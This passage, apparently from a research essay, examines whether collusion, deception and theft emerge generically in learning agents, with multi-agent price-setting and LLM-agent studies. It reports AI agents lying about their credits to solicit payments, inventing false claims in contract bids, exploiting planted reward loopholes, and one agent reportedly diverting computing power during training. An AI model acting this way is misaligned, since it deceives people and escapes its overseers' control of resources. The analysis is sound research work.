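High prices alone don't prove collusion, which economists define by the incentives that keep prices high. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically lowered the undercutting program's discounted profits by 3 or 4 per cent.

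Two further results fit the idea of a learned threat. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, gained little, and so did short-sighted programs. When a program gave the next period's profit only 35 per cent of the weight of the present period's, the gain was 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price to the nearest available price.

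The losers here are the customers. A formula stands in for them, so they can't learn to resist.

### Collusion or too little exploration

Economists now distinguish two explanations for high prices. In genuine collusion, the prospect of retaliation keeps prices high. In spurious collusion, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains, the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. The paper derives a way for Q-learners to lock in high prices and classes the result as spurious.

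The most thorough challenge to Calvano and colleagues comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, switched learning off, and examined the finished policies. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and a one-period undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. So far this confirms the original. But several other tests looked less like a threat:

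- Forcing one program to raise its price also made the rival cut, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 possible combinations of past prices led back to the same price or cycle. The return to high prices would therefore follow any disturbance at all.
- When a program faced an opponent that cooperated until undercut and then retaliated forever, 77 per cent of programs undercut it within four periods.
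- The best possible policy against each program's own partner would have raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent on average.

I find the first two points less damaging than they look. A strategy that protects an agreed price may respond to any departure from it, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92 per cent of their sessions returned to the same prices whatever prices they started from, and took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. They also found that after a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if they were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

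The last point is the most serious, because a threat is weak if it leaves a profitable way to cheat. The two papers disagree on this. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions neither program could improve on its policy along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier check covered only single departures from the usual policy, whereas theirs allowed a program to keep deviating. But Calvano and colleagues describe comparing each policy with the best response to its rival, so this may not fully explain the difference. The training also differed. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the available gain fell to 10.4 per cent.

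In both papers, high prices depended on programs facing the partners they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. The programs then regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also changed the partners, but with learning switched off, and prices fell to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Many agents in the Trading Game likewise would not trade with unfamiliar agents.

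Other recent work mostly points to limited exploration as an explanation for high prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists two conditions for spurious collusion, among others: a low exploration rate and a rule that updates only the value of the chosen price. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a study by Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs moved to competitive prices once they also learned what other prices would have earned. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) gets high prices from simpler programs that cannot punish anyone. By contrast, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a program, trained against other algorithms, that punishes undercutting enough to make it unprofitable and then returns to the high price. So reward can produce a working threat, though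 it often doesn't.

More capable programs should keep prices high if the threats are genuine. But if the current programs have just not explored enough, more capable ones might find the profitable undercut and bring prices down. In that case, the high prices would be an unusual example of harm caused by optimising too little.

Some of the effect may also come from the simulation. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes exploration during training as a "costless pre-game", whereas a real firm would lose money by trying bad prices. Evidence from real markets is suggestive but can't identify the mechanism. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

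High prices are therefore more likely than learned punishment to be a generic result. They appear in a borrowed model, with several kinds of program, and without any action designed to harm. Nearly all the evidence for learned punishment comes from Q-learning in simple markets and is still disputed.

### Gaming a tax schedule

Agents can free-ride on a tax system by timing their income. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues trained agents to earn income in a simulated economy that taxed them and shared out the proceeds. Some learned to game the tax schedule by alternating between high and low incomes, which lowers an agent's total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax takes half of the first 10 coins in each period and a tenth of anything above that. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in total, but one that earns 20 and then nothing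 pays 6. The tax rules create this opportunity, but they contain no instruction to look for it.

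## Agents built on language models

Many researchers now build agents on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Such an agent reads a description of its situation and replies with a message or an action. It can lie, steal and bargain from the first round, but it is a weaker test of whether such behaviour needs an evolutionary history, because it learned from text written by people, who have that history.

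Unlike agents trained from random weights by reinforcement learning alone, language models can inherit theft, deception and dominance from the novels, news reports and forum posts they learn from, which are full of such behaviour. If two language models both deceive, this is therefore weaker evidence that deception arises independently, because both may have picked it up from similar text. *AI Deception* lists imitation of training data as one source of deceptive tendencies, alongside badly specified rewards and goals that generalise wrongly. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale to the programs in *Deal or No Deal?*, which first learned from human negotiations.

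Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, put groups of language-model agents into 15 kinds of situation. Sellers drifted towards high prices without being told to collude. Agents sharing a limited supply of cheap computing time could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue, and some used this to keep the cheap supply for themselves. Warnings often failed to stop such behaviour. The researchers conclude that the agents reproduce "familiar failure patterns from human societies". We would expect this of programs trained on human writing, so the close resemblance adds to the doubt about whether these traits arose independently of human evolution.

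Language models can still provide evidence if researchers measure how their behaviour changes during training. A model has already learned from human text when an experiment begins, so its behaviour at the start gives a baseline. If it steals more after training by reward, the text alone does not explain the increase. A second copy of the model, trained for just as long in a game where stealing brings no reward, would improve the comparison. Few experiments come close to this design.

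### Twenty games instead of 25 million

Hide-and-seek gives some idea of how much prior knowledge matters. *AgentGarten* (2026), a report from the MirroS lab, used the game again with agents built on a pretrained model. One hider prepared the scene, and then one seeker took its turn. Each saw only computer-generated images from its own viewpoint and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the agents reviewed what had gone wrong and added notes to a "playbook", which they read before the next round.

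| Strategy | Untrained agents, 2019 | Pretrained agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building shelters | About 25 million games | Round 4, or at most 20 games |
| Using ramps to get in | About 100 million games | Round 10, or at most 50 games |

The pretrained agents already knew what walls and ramps are for, so they mainly had to learn how to move the objects into place. One seeker, for example, fell short of a wall, pushed the ramp closer and tried again. The 2019 agents had to discover both what the objects could be used for and how to move them. *AgentGarten* warns against reading the figures as a direct ratio of efficiency. The counts come from one recorded run, and a single Python program can contain many movements, whereas the 2019 agents chose each step separately.

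Even so, the gap is large enough to change how we should read other experiments. If a language-model agent steals in its third game, reward from three games is unlikely to have created the behaviour from nothing. Reward is more likely to have produced behaviour that is absent at first and appears only after long training.

Prior knowledge can help agents cooperate too. In another of the lab's worlds, two cars with separate drivers had to swap ends of a bridge wide enough for only one car. Over four rounds, the time until both arrived fell from 71 seconds to 41. The agents had a common aim, so neither lost anything by giving way, unlike an agent that yielded in Chicken Coop.

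### How models behave before any training in the game

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* measured a language model's starting level of deception without trying to change it. Copies of Llama 3.2 played 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, with four to eight players per game. One or more players were secretly impostors, who won by killing crewmates until the two sides were equal in number. When someone found a body or called a meeting, the survivors spoke in turn and then voted on whom to eject. The impostors therefore had a reason to deceive, although they weren't instructed to.

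Another language model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive remarks into types. It classed 91.2 per cent as equivocation (vague or noncommittal statements, such as a claim to have been near a room without really seeing what happened). Only 2.2 per cent were classed as outright falsehoods and 0.7 per cent as concealment, and the rest were unclassified.

It is doubtful whether most of this was deception. Equivocation was also the most common type among crewmates, who had no wrongdoing to hide, so it may just be the model's usual style. It also had no clear benefit. It made up 93.4 per cent of deceptive remarks in winning games and 90.5 per cent in losing ones, and the mix of types did not differ significantly between them. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, which the study interprets as a response to suspicion, but games with more ejections also have more meetings and therefore more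 remarks of every kind.

The model seldom told outright lies, although people who write about such games describe plenty of lying. The study suggests that safety training penalises false statements but not vague ones. If so, the baseline reflects both human text and earlier training by reward, which had pushed the model towards honesty, at least in what it said outright.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, language models write Python programs to play Gathering or Clean Up instead of playing directly. All ten agents run the same program, which the model then revises three times. The model is told to maximize the reward per agent. Between revisions, it receives only the average reward in one version of the experiment, while in the other it also receives Perolat and colleagues' four measures of the group, which include equality and peace.

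The models wrote elaborate combat routines for Gathering when given only the reward. When they also received the extra measures, they divided the map into territories and the agents did not attack each other. The total reward per step hardly differed between the two conditions, at 3.47 and 3.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.58 and 4.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The combat routines are odd because the rewards did not favor fighting. In the original Gathering, an agent could gain by removing its rival. Here every agent runs the same program and the score is the average over all ten, so whatever one agent gains by attacking, another loses. Apples also regrow on a fixed schedule, so removing an agent does not create more of them. The models may have learned from human text that games with beams are about shooting. They also had a ready-made function for aiming the beam, which may have led them to use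 it. A reader who saw only the finished programs could easily mistake the fighting for a response to reward.

In Clean Up, the extra measures made a bigger difference, raising the total reward of Gemini's programs by 54 per cent and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. The reward-only programs gave some agents fixed cleaning duties while others ate the apples. This division of labour was unequal, but it was not free-riding, because a single author had assigned the jobs.

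### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared different models in a more open world built by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents had more than 120 possible actions, including voting on new laws, writing blogs and paying one another. Their energy ran down constantly, they needed credits to restore it, and they died if it reached zero.

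The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and appeared in a constitution, in the agents' instructions and in the descriptions of the actions. But the instructions also named an action for stealing credits, while warning that it was illegal and risky. They told agents that they could "assert social dominance through physical interactions" to gain influence, and gave punching and intimidation as examples. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and another's was to take what it could and trade in secrets. The prompt supplied the ideas of theft and dominance, so these agents did not have to invent them or recall them from training.

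The results below combine the crime totals in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's web page on the project, with the survivors and confirmed lies in the paper:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

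Claude's agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies, 18, not counting 11 deceptive statements they made as part of declared experiments. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. This fits the definition of deception well, since the statement was false and invited a payment.

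The ledger also helped check automatic judgements of deception. A language model flagged 44 statements as deceptive in the Mixed and Gemini towns, but the records confirmed only 17. Some flagged statements were true reports of thefts and fires, and others were claims that nobody could check.

Comparing the totals is misleading because the towns did not last equally long. All the Grok agents died within about four days, so they committed their 183 crimes in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 4.6 per agent per day. Gemini's ten agents lived for all 15 days and committed 683 crimes, which is also about 4.6 per agent per day. Claude's agents told more lies in total than Grok's, but most of that difference disappears when adjusted for time, since both told roughly one confirmed lie per agent every eight to ten days.

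The totals also do not show that living in the town made the agents worse. Akkil and colleagues describe Gemini's cumulative total as rising in nearly a straight line, so its daily rate stayed about the same. The company reports repeated late escalation on its web page, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The agents kept memories of what had happened, but nobody trained the models further, so the experiment measures what each model did with a given prompt and history.

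The agents also showed little sign of a general drive to survive. The GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days because they neglected the tasks needed to stay alive, and in the Mixed town an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

### What one run per town can establish

A single run can show that a behavior is possible. If the ledger shows that an agent lied about its credits, then an agent built on that model can do so despite a rule against it. But one run is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, or whether one model does it more than another. Ten agents in one town are not ten independent cases, because they react to each other and one attack can lead to several more.

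Emergence AI says it ran each setup several times, and that the exact numbers varied but the general character of each town stayed the same. It reports one representative run for each setup. Without the totals from the other runs, readers can't tell whether the gap between 683 and 183 is larger than the usual variation.

Repeats by another group suggest that crime counts vary widely between runs. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town from the published material and ran it with a newer Grok model. Three runs under identical rules produced between 0 and 33 crimes. Five runs of a later version, which added penalties for proven crimes, produced between 2 and 123. Their town was smaller and ran for only two or three days, with energy falling five times faster, so the figures do not carry over directly to the original. But the Grok town was one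 of the most violent in the original study, and here Grok agents committed no crimes in one run. A single run with no crimes, such as Claude's, is therefore weak evidence on its own.

The rebuilt town also shows how much a result can depend on one role. The agent instructed to manufacture conflict committed 90 per cent of the crimes in one study and 86 per cent in the next. Agents gained influence from crime, but when Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed the effects of that influence, crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. This agent's behaviour seems to have depended more on its instructions than on what it gained.

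This complicates the company's claim that agents pick up norms from those around them. In the original study, Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4 per cent in the Mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that less violent neighbours restrained them. However, a Grok agent had the conflict-making role in the all-Grok town, while a Gemini agent had it in the Mixed town. If that role caused most of the trouble, as it did in the rebuilt town, Grok's rate would have fallen whoever the neighbours were. Giving each model every role in turn would distinguish between the two explanations.

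The evidence that Claude's agents learned bad habits from others is weaker. The company's web page reports that they took up intimidation and theft in the Mixed town. But the paper records a total of three punches, thefts or acts of arson in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents there, all committed by one agent whose role was to take risks that others avoid.

The differences between models count against the simplest version of the human-text explanation. All four models learned from large amounts of human writing, so if that were enough to determine their behaviour, the towns should have been more alike. Developers choose different texts and train their models differently afterwards. Some of that later training uses reward, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reward.

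### When agents revise their own strategies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring change. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent has a private profile of its abilities, costs and limits. The client sees only what the bidders say about themselves. An auditor sees the profiles as well and records every false claim, but has no influence on the outcome. GPT-4o played both client and auditor, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human readers.

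After a session, the agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The underlying model did not change. The researchers ran each of six models three times and measured behaviour before and after one rewrite.

When the instructions did not mention deception, most of the deception was already there before the agents had revised anything. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood started at between 84 and 94 per cent, depending on the model, and rose in all six models, to between 90 and 98 per cent after the rewrite. The average rose from 88 to 94 per cent, or about three more scenarios out of 50, but the high starting rates left little room for an increase.

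Other measures had more room to grow. The researchers also tested agents whose instructions allowed them to deceive, which makes a useful comparison. These are averages over the six models:

| | Deception not mentioned, before rewrite | Deception allowed, before rewrite | Deception not mentioned, after rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a falsehood | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Share of communication that was deceptive | 48% | 67% | 63% |
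| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Contracts won | 6% | 7% | 37% |

Permission to deceive increased lying about as much as the rewrite did, but it barely helped agents win more contracts. The rewrite raised the share of contracts won from 6 to 37 per cent, so the extra lying cannot explain most of that increase. The model whose communication became deceptive fastest, DeepSeek, had the smallest improvement in win rate.

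Ying and colleagues think the agents learned to tell more convincing lies. The agents may also have learned what appealed to the client, or how to write a better bid. Researchers could test this by removing the false claims from the revised bids and seeing whether the client still chose them.

When the researchers asked the agents to assess their own statements, the agents identified every deception the auditor had found, except where their instructions had guided them towards deceiving. Under that guidance, Gemini missed about a third of its false statements and Qwen about 30 per cent. The agents therefore had some idea of what they were doing, and most of the falsehoods were probably not simple mistakes.

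The researchers also guided some agents towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, so reducing deception did not have to mean losing. But Gemini was still not very honest. The deceptive share of its communication fell to about 40 per cent, while the number of distinct false claims rose to more than five per session. The researchers interpret that number as a sign of more intense rhetoric, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims, and by that definition Gemini told more lies even though they made up less of what it said.

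Deception-guided strategies transferred to new scenarios better than honesty-guided ones. Gemini and Qwen won all nine new contracts with their deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won six with its honesty-guided strategy. Ying and colleagues infer that deception is a general skill, whereas honest bidding must be tailored to each case. That is plausible, but nine scenarios is a small sample.

The study also describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative cannot displace from a population. A single rewrite cannot test that, because there was no population in which honest bidders could try to spread among deceptive ones over many generations. The study shows that a chance to reflect on a competition can increase deception in models that already deceive most of the time, but not that reward would create deception in a model that began honest.

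### Training by reward

*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, which NeurIPS listed in 2025, comes closest to the right kind of training. The researchers built five games, each with a deliberate flaw that a player could exploit for extra reward. Some flaws involved a proxy for the real goal, some involved tools, and some let the model evaluate its own work. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models in these games, without training them on anything malicious.

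The models consistently learned to exploit the flaws, gaining reward instead of doing the task correctly or safely. Since the training changed their behaviour, human text cannot be the whole explanation, although it may have made the exploits easier to find. The models also carried their strategies over to new tasks, which they could not have done if they had only memorised where one loophole was.

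But the experimenters planted the loophole, which makes it close to a design artefact. Exploiting a flawed score also need not involve robbing or misleading another agent, so the result is better evidence of a general tendency to take whatever brings reward than of theft, deception or dominance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, in which the models revised programs in response to reward, found no sign of cheating in its ordinary experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 found five ways to tamper with the game, but only after it was instructed to look for them. One of them multiplied the reward by up to 59.

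The problem of inherited behaviour also arose in the loophole experiment, where other models picked up the exploits from data that a trained model had produced, without going through the reward training themselves. Someone who saw only those models might conclude that they had discovered the exploits independently. A language model could pick up theft and deception from human writing in much the same way.

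Outside games, an agent called ROME reportedly diverted computing power while Alibaba was training it by reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training system. This would be evidence that reward produced the behaviour only if the same model, given the same access before that training, did not divert computing power.

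## Whether the environments guaranteed the results

Agents that start with random parameters have learned nothing from human text, but people still design the environments they learn in. A designer can build in theft or dominance by supplying an action for it, rewarding it, or choosing payoffs that leave no better option. The table below shows which of these applied in the main experiments where agents started without human data. An act counts as directly rewarded if the environment gives reward for the act itself, not only for what the agent gains by it.

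| Behaviour | Purpose-made action? | Rewarded directly? | Best reply on payoffs alone? | What removes or weakens it | How often it appeared | Repeated by another group or algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting rivals (Gathering) | Yes, a beam | No | Yes, if food is scarce | Plentiful food, short removals | More often with scarcity | Yes |
| Overharvesting (commons game) | No | Yes, each apple | Yes, with enough neighbours | Fewer agents, shared reward | All three SocialJax maps | Yes, several times |
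| Free-riding (Clean Up) | No | No | Yes, if another agent cleans | A reward for fairness | 10 of 10 two-agent runs | Yes |
| Tolerated theft (Trading Game) | No | No | Unclear | A weaker night penalty | 4 of 15 runs | None known |
| Hiding (hide-and-seek) | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested | All reported runs | Yes, with pretrained agents |
| Disguising one's role (Rescue the General, red agent) | No | Yes, by a bonus | Probably | Removing the bonus | Only in runs with the bonus | None known |
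| False messages to a trusting team | No | No | Yes, while the team trusts them | A team that keeps learning | All three tasks | None known |
| Bluffing (poker, Stratego) | No | No | Yes | Revealing the hidden cards or pieces | Several programs | Yes |
| Hierarchy (Chicken Coop) | Yes, "hawk" | Yes | Yes | Hiding opponents' identities | All 300 populations | Only in related models |
| Extortion (repeated prisoner's dilemma) | No | No | Yes, against a simple learner | An equally far-sighted opponent | Averages only | Yes |
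| High prices (simulated market) | No | Yes, through profit | Not within a single period | No memory, unfamiliar partners | Most pairs | Yes, but the cause is disputed |

The most reliable results are mostly ones that we could have worked out from the payoffs. All 300 populations in Chicken Coop formed hierarchies, but a little algebra shows that one agent in each pair should yield. Tolerated theft is much harder to predict, and it appeared in only about a quarter of runs. Bluffing comes closest to passing every test, because several programs do it with ordinary moves and no bonus, but we could also have derived it mathematically without training a program.

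### What the designers chose

In most of these games, agents compete for limited resources, repeatedly meet the same rivals, and earn separate rewards, but a designer could have chosen other conditions. Johanson and colleagues point out that natural environments are only a "vanishingly tiny slice" of all possible ones, and the worlds in these experiments are also a small, unrepresentative sample.

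Whether agents overharvest can depend on how many of them the researcher chooses to train together. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained groups of different sizes in the same orchard. Groups of two to four agents kept it productive, but groups of five to seven stripped it bare. In a larger group, the agent that takes the last apple in a patch bears a smaller share of the future loss.

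Designers also often have a behaviour in mind when they build a world. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 multi-agent worlds and a rough chart of the social skills each might call for, which lists deception for six of them. Garbus and Pollack compare the campfire in the Trading Game to the "home base" in a 1978 account of how early humans shared food. The agents have no ancestors, but designers may have built some of what people know about human and animal history into the rules the agents learn under.

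Selective reporting makes this worse, because striking behaviour is more likely to be published. Garbus and Pollack analysed their fifth run separately because they found its behaviour "so interesting". They also described the other four, so we can calculate a rate for tolerated theft. Many studies give no such count, and nobody knows how many worlds researchers abandoned because the agents only wandered and ate. If a curious behaviour arises by chance in 5 per cent of runs, a laboratory that does 20 runs has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

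The studies also share authors and software. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote the papers that introduced Gathering, the commons game, Clean Up, Fruit Market and Melting Pot, and also worked on the study by Willis and colleagues. Other groups often reuse these environments. In *Fairness over Equality*, for example, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of the 2017 commons game. They again saw overharvesting and conflict, but they also used deep Q-networks, the same kind of learner as in the original study.

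A standard formula shows how much such overlap can matter. If every pair of n studies has a correlation of r, together they carry as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent studies. With ten studies and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.8. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so this figure is just an illustration, but it shows why a long list of experiments on related orchards should not impress us as much as an equally long list of unrelated animals.

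### Scarcity, rivals and surprises

Animals in nature also face scarce food and rivals they recognise, and one bird's meal does not feed another, so an environment is not rigged just because it has scarcity, recognisable rivals and separate rewards. Nor does the convergence argument imply that theft will appear everywhere, since frigatebirds can rob boobies only where boobies live. An experiment therefore tests the argument properly if the experimenter sets the problem and leaves the agents to find the response. The objection is much stronger when the experimenter supplies the response as well, for example by giving agents a bonus for misleading others.

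Designers do not always know which behaviour their worlds reward. Willis and colleagues found that in Externality Mushrooms, a Melting Pot world that looks like a social dilemma, eating green mushrooms is the better choice even for an agent that maximises only its own reward. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give 1 point to the eater, or green ones, which give 2 points divided among all five. Red looks like the selfish choice because an agent gets only 0.4 points from a green mushroom. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and each agent also gains when others eat the extra green ones.

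Agents that trained in the full group from the start still ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, and so earned less. They learned to prefer green only when the researchers began with one agent, which gets all 2 points from a green mushroom, and added the others gradually. The full groups ate red because the benefit of eating green came too late for the learning algorithm to connect it to the choice, not because the payoffs guaranteed selfish behaviour. Behaviour that looks greedy can therefore be a failure of learning rather than a generic response to competition.

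Designers can build a behaviour into an environment by accident, so their surprise at it does not show that the behaviour is generic. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers surprised their designers by surfing on boxes, which depended on a quirk of the simulated physics.

It is more informative to vary the conditions and record where a behaviour starts and stops. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues did this for a harmless trait, grouping together, in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026). Their agents earned 1 point for each target they found and nothing for staying close to others. They could not see targets, but they could see nearby agents and whether those agents had recently found one. With a short visual range, the agents searched alone. Above a certain range, they wandered at random, changing direction on most steps, until they saw a successful neighbour and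 headed straight for it. The population then gathered into clusters.

The researchers tested the conditions for grouping more thoroughly than any experiment has tested those for theft. They varied the visual range, the number of targets, how long a target took to return, and how long a successful agent stayed marked. When a target became unavailable to everyone after one agent found it, grouping required a longer visual range. A simple mathematical model comparing the time taken by the two ways of searching roughly predicted where agents would switch between them. The researchers also used an algorithm called Projective Simulation, which none of the theft or dominance experiments used. The environment still helped by letting agents see who had just eaten, but the study shows how grouping depends on that information.

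### Weighing expected and unexpected results

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. The odds that a trait is generic, after we see a result, are the earlier odds multiplied by

(chance of the result if the trait is generic) / (chance of the result if it is a design artefact)

Suppose we start with even odds. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from any experiment:

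| Kind of result | Chance if generic | Chance if artefact | Probability that it is generic, after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on either view | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Unlikely on either view, but much more so for an artefact | 30% | 5% | 86% |

The first result is much more reliable, but it is very weak evidence because we would have expected it anyway. About 33 independent repeats of it would move the odds as far as the second result does once. A hierarchy in Chicken Coop is close to the first case. Tolerated theft may be more like the second, but we would have to know how often an artefact of the night penalty would produce it.

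Selective reporting can remove much of this advantage. The figure of 86 per cent holds only if the experimenters did one run and would have published any result. If they did 20 runs and reported only that the behaviour appeared at least once, the chance of that report would be over 99 per cent for a generic trait and 64 per cent for an artefact. The probability that the trait is generic would then fall to 61 per cent. Publishing the full count would solve the problem, because 6 cases in 20 would suggest a generic trait, while 1 in 20 would suggest an artefact.

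Failing to find a behaviour can also be weak evidence. If a generic trait appears in only 30 per cent of runs, a single run without it lowers the probability that the trait is generic from 50 to 42 per cent.

### Rewarding fairness

Changing the rewards is another way to find out what the environments contributed. If agents exploit one another because they are rewarded separately, rewarding each one partly for how well the others do should stop the exploitation.

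Hughes and colleagues tried this in 2018 with inequity aversion, an idea from behavioural economics. They subtracted two penalties from each agent's reward:

α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0)

β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older rewards count for less and less, and the sum covers the other N − 1 agents. The first penalty applies when others are ahead and the second when the agent itself is ahead. The researchers compare them to envy and guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which weights being behind a hundred times as heavily as being ahead.

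Guilt kept the river clean in Clean Up, but only when every agent in the group had it. The researchers describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, their version of the commons game. Envy did nothing for Clean Up, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five could stop the overharvesting by fining those responsible. This was extremely wasteful, because each fine cancelled out the value of 51 apples.

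When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. Inequity aversion therefore seems to have worked partly by giving agents early warning of a loss that would otherwise have come too late for them to learn from.

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on whether agents acquire harmful drives. Two agents sat in separate rooms, and one had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples, but gained nothing from it. Agents that learned only from their own apples did not press the button, but envious agents did. Ordinary reward had not made the selfish agents hostile in general, whereas a reward meant to encourage fairness led agents to do harm for no material gain.

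A later test was less favourable to inequity aversion. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where attempts to clean failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it tried to clean at least 50 times in a game of 1,000 steps. Each method had ten runs:

| What each agent learned from | Both cleaned | One cleaned | Neither cleaned | Total reward per step |
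|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

The agents that learned from their own reward are a clearer case of free-riding than the failed groups in the original Clean Up, because here one agent did work that benefited the other. Pairs that shared their rewards divided the work in the same way, but we should not call that free-riding, because the cleaner received half of everything its partner ate.

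The combined method gives each agent a value of

(0.3 × own^0.2 + 0.7 × other's^0.2)^5

where "own" and "other's" are the rewards that the two agents go on to collect. If each collects 10, the value is 10. If one collects 20 and the other nothing, the value to the one with 20 is only about 0.05. This explains why both agents cleaned, but such agents care more about their partner's reward than about their own. They also need to know what their partner receives, and the researchers had to search for the right numbers. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs.

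### Sharing part of the reward

Willis and colleagues measured how much reward sharing is necessary. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They first trained seven agents without sharing, so that the agents in the orchard had learned to strip it before sharing began. They then lowered s in steps and continued training.

The orchard recovered fully in all five runs once agents kept 29 per cent of their own reward. With seven agents, each of the others receives about 12 per cent, so an agent's own apples can still count two and a half times as much towards its reward as any one neighbour's. Clean Up needed slightly more sharing, with agents keeping 25 per cent. At the end of training in Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river full time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others'.

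This is good evidence that overharvesting depended on separate rewards. It also shows that the behavior was not very persistent, since the agents had learned it over long training but stopped when it no longer increased their rewards. However, sharing rewards did not make them efficient. The seven agents together still collected less than one could alone, so they would all have been better off if six had stopped harvesting and shared the seventh's harvest.

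It also did not protect them from selfish agents. When the researchers replaced some of the restrained harvesters with agents trained on their own reward, the selfish agents always did better than they would have by showing restraint, no matter how many of the others were selfish.

### When fairness leads to attacks

Equal rewards are a poor measure of fairness when agents start with different advantages. Demir and colleagues gave five agents 0.5 points for each apple and the other five 1.5 points. When agents learned only from these rewards, those that got less per apple shot at others more than those that got more.

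The researchers then added inequity aversion. The low earners were nearly always behind, so they were penalized constantly and eventually stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high earners. Another method rewarded agents for keeping their rewards close to the others' average. Under this method, both groups fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. The researchers infer that the low earners were targeting the high earners, since removing one narrows the gap in rewards.

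Demir and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each agent with its own record. They rescaled its recent rewards so that 0 was the lowest level it had reached and 1 the highest. A low earner that was harvesting well by its own standards then no longer looked like a victim, and the gap in removals between the two groups disappeared. But a designer first has to notice the inequality, and the targeted attacks show that a reward can easily create the kind of aggression it was meant to prevent.

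Other researchers have tried to reduce the reward lost through enforcement. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, adjust the probability that an agent punishes a defector, which avoids many punishments that sacrifice reward and achieve little. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) penalises three kinds of failure separately, so that researchers can remove one penalty at a time and see its effect.

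### Cooperative agents among strangers

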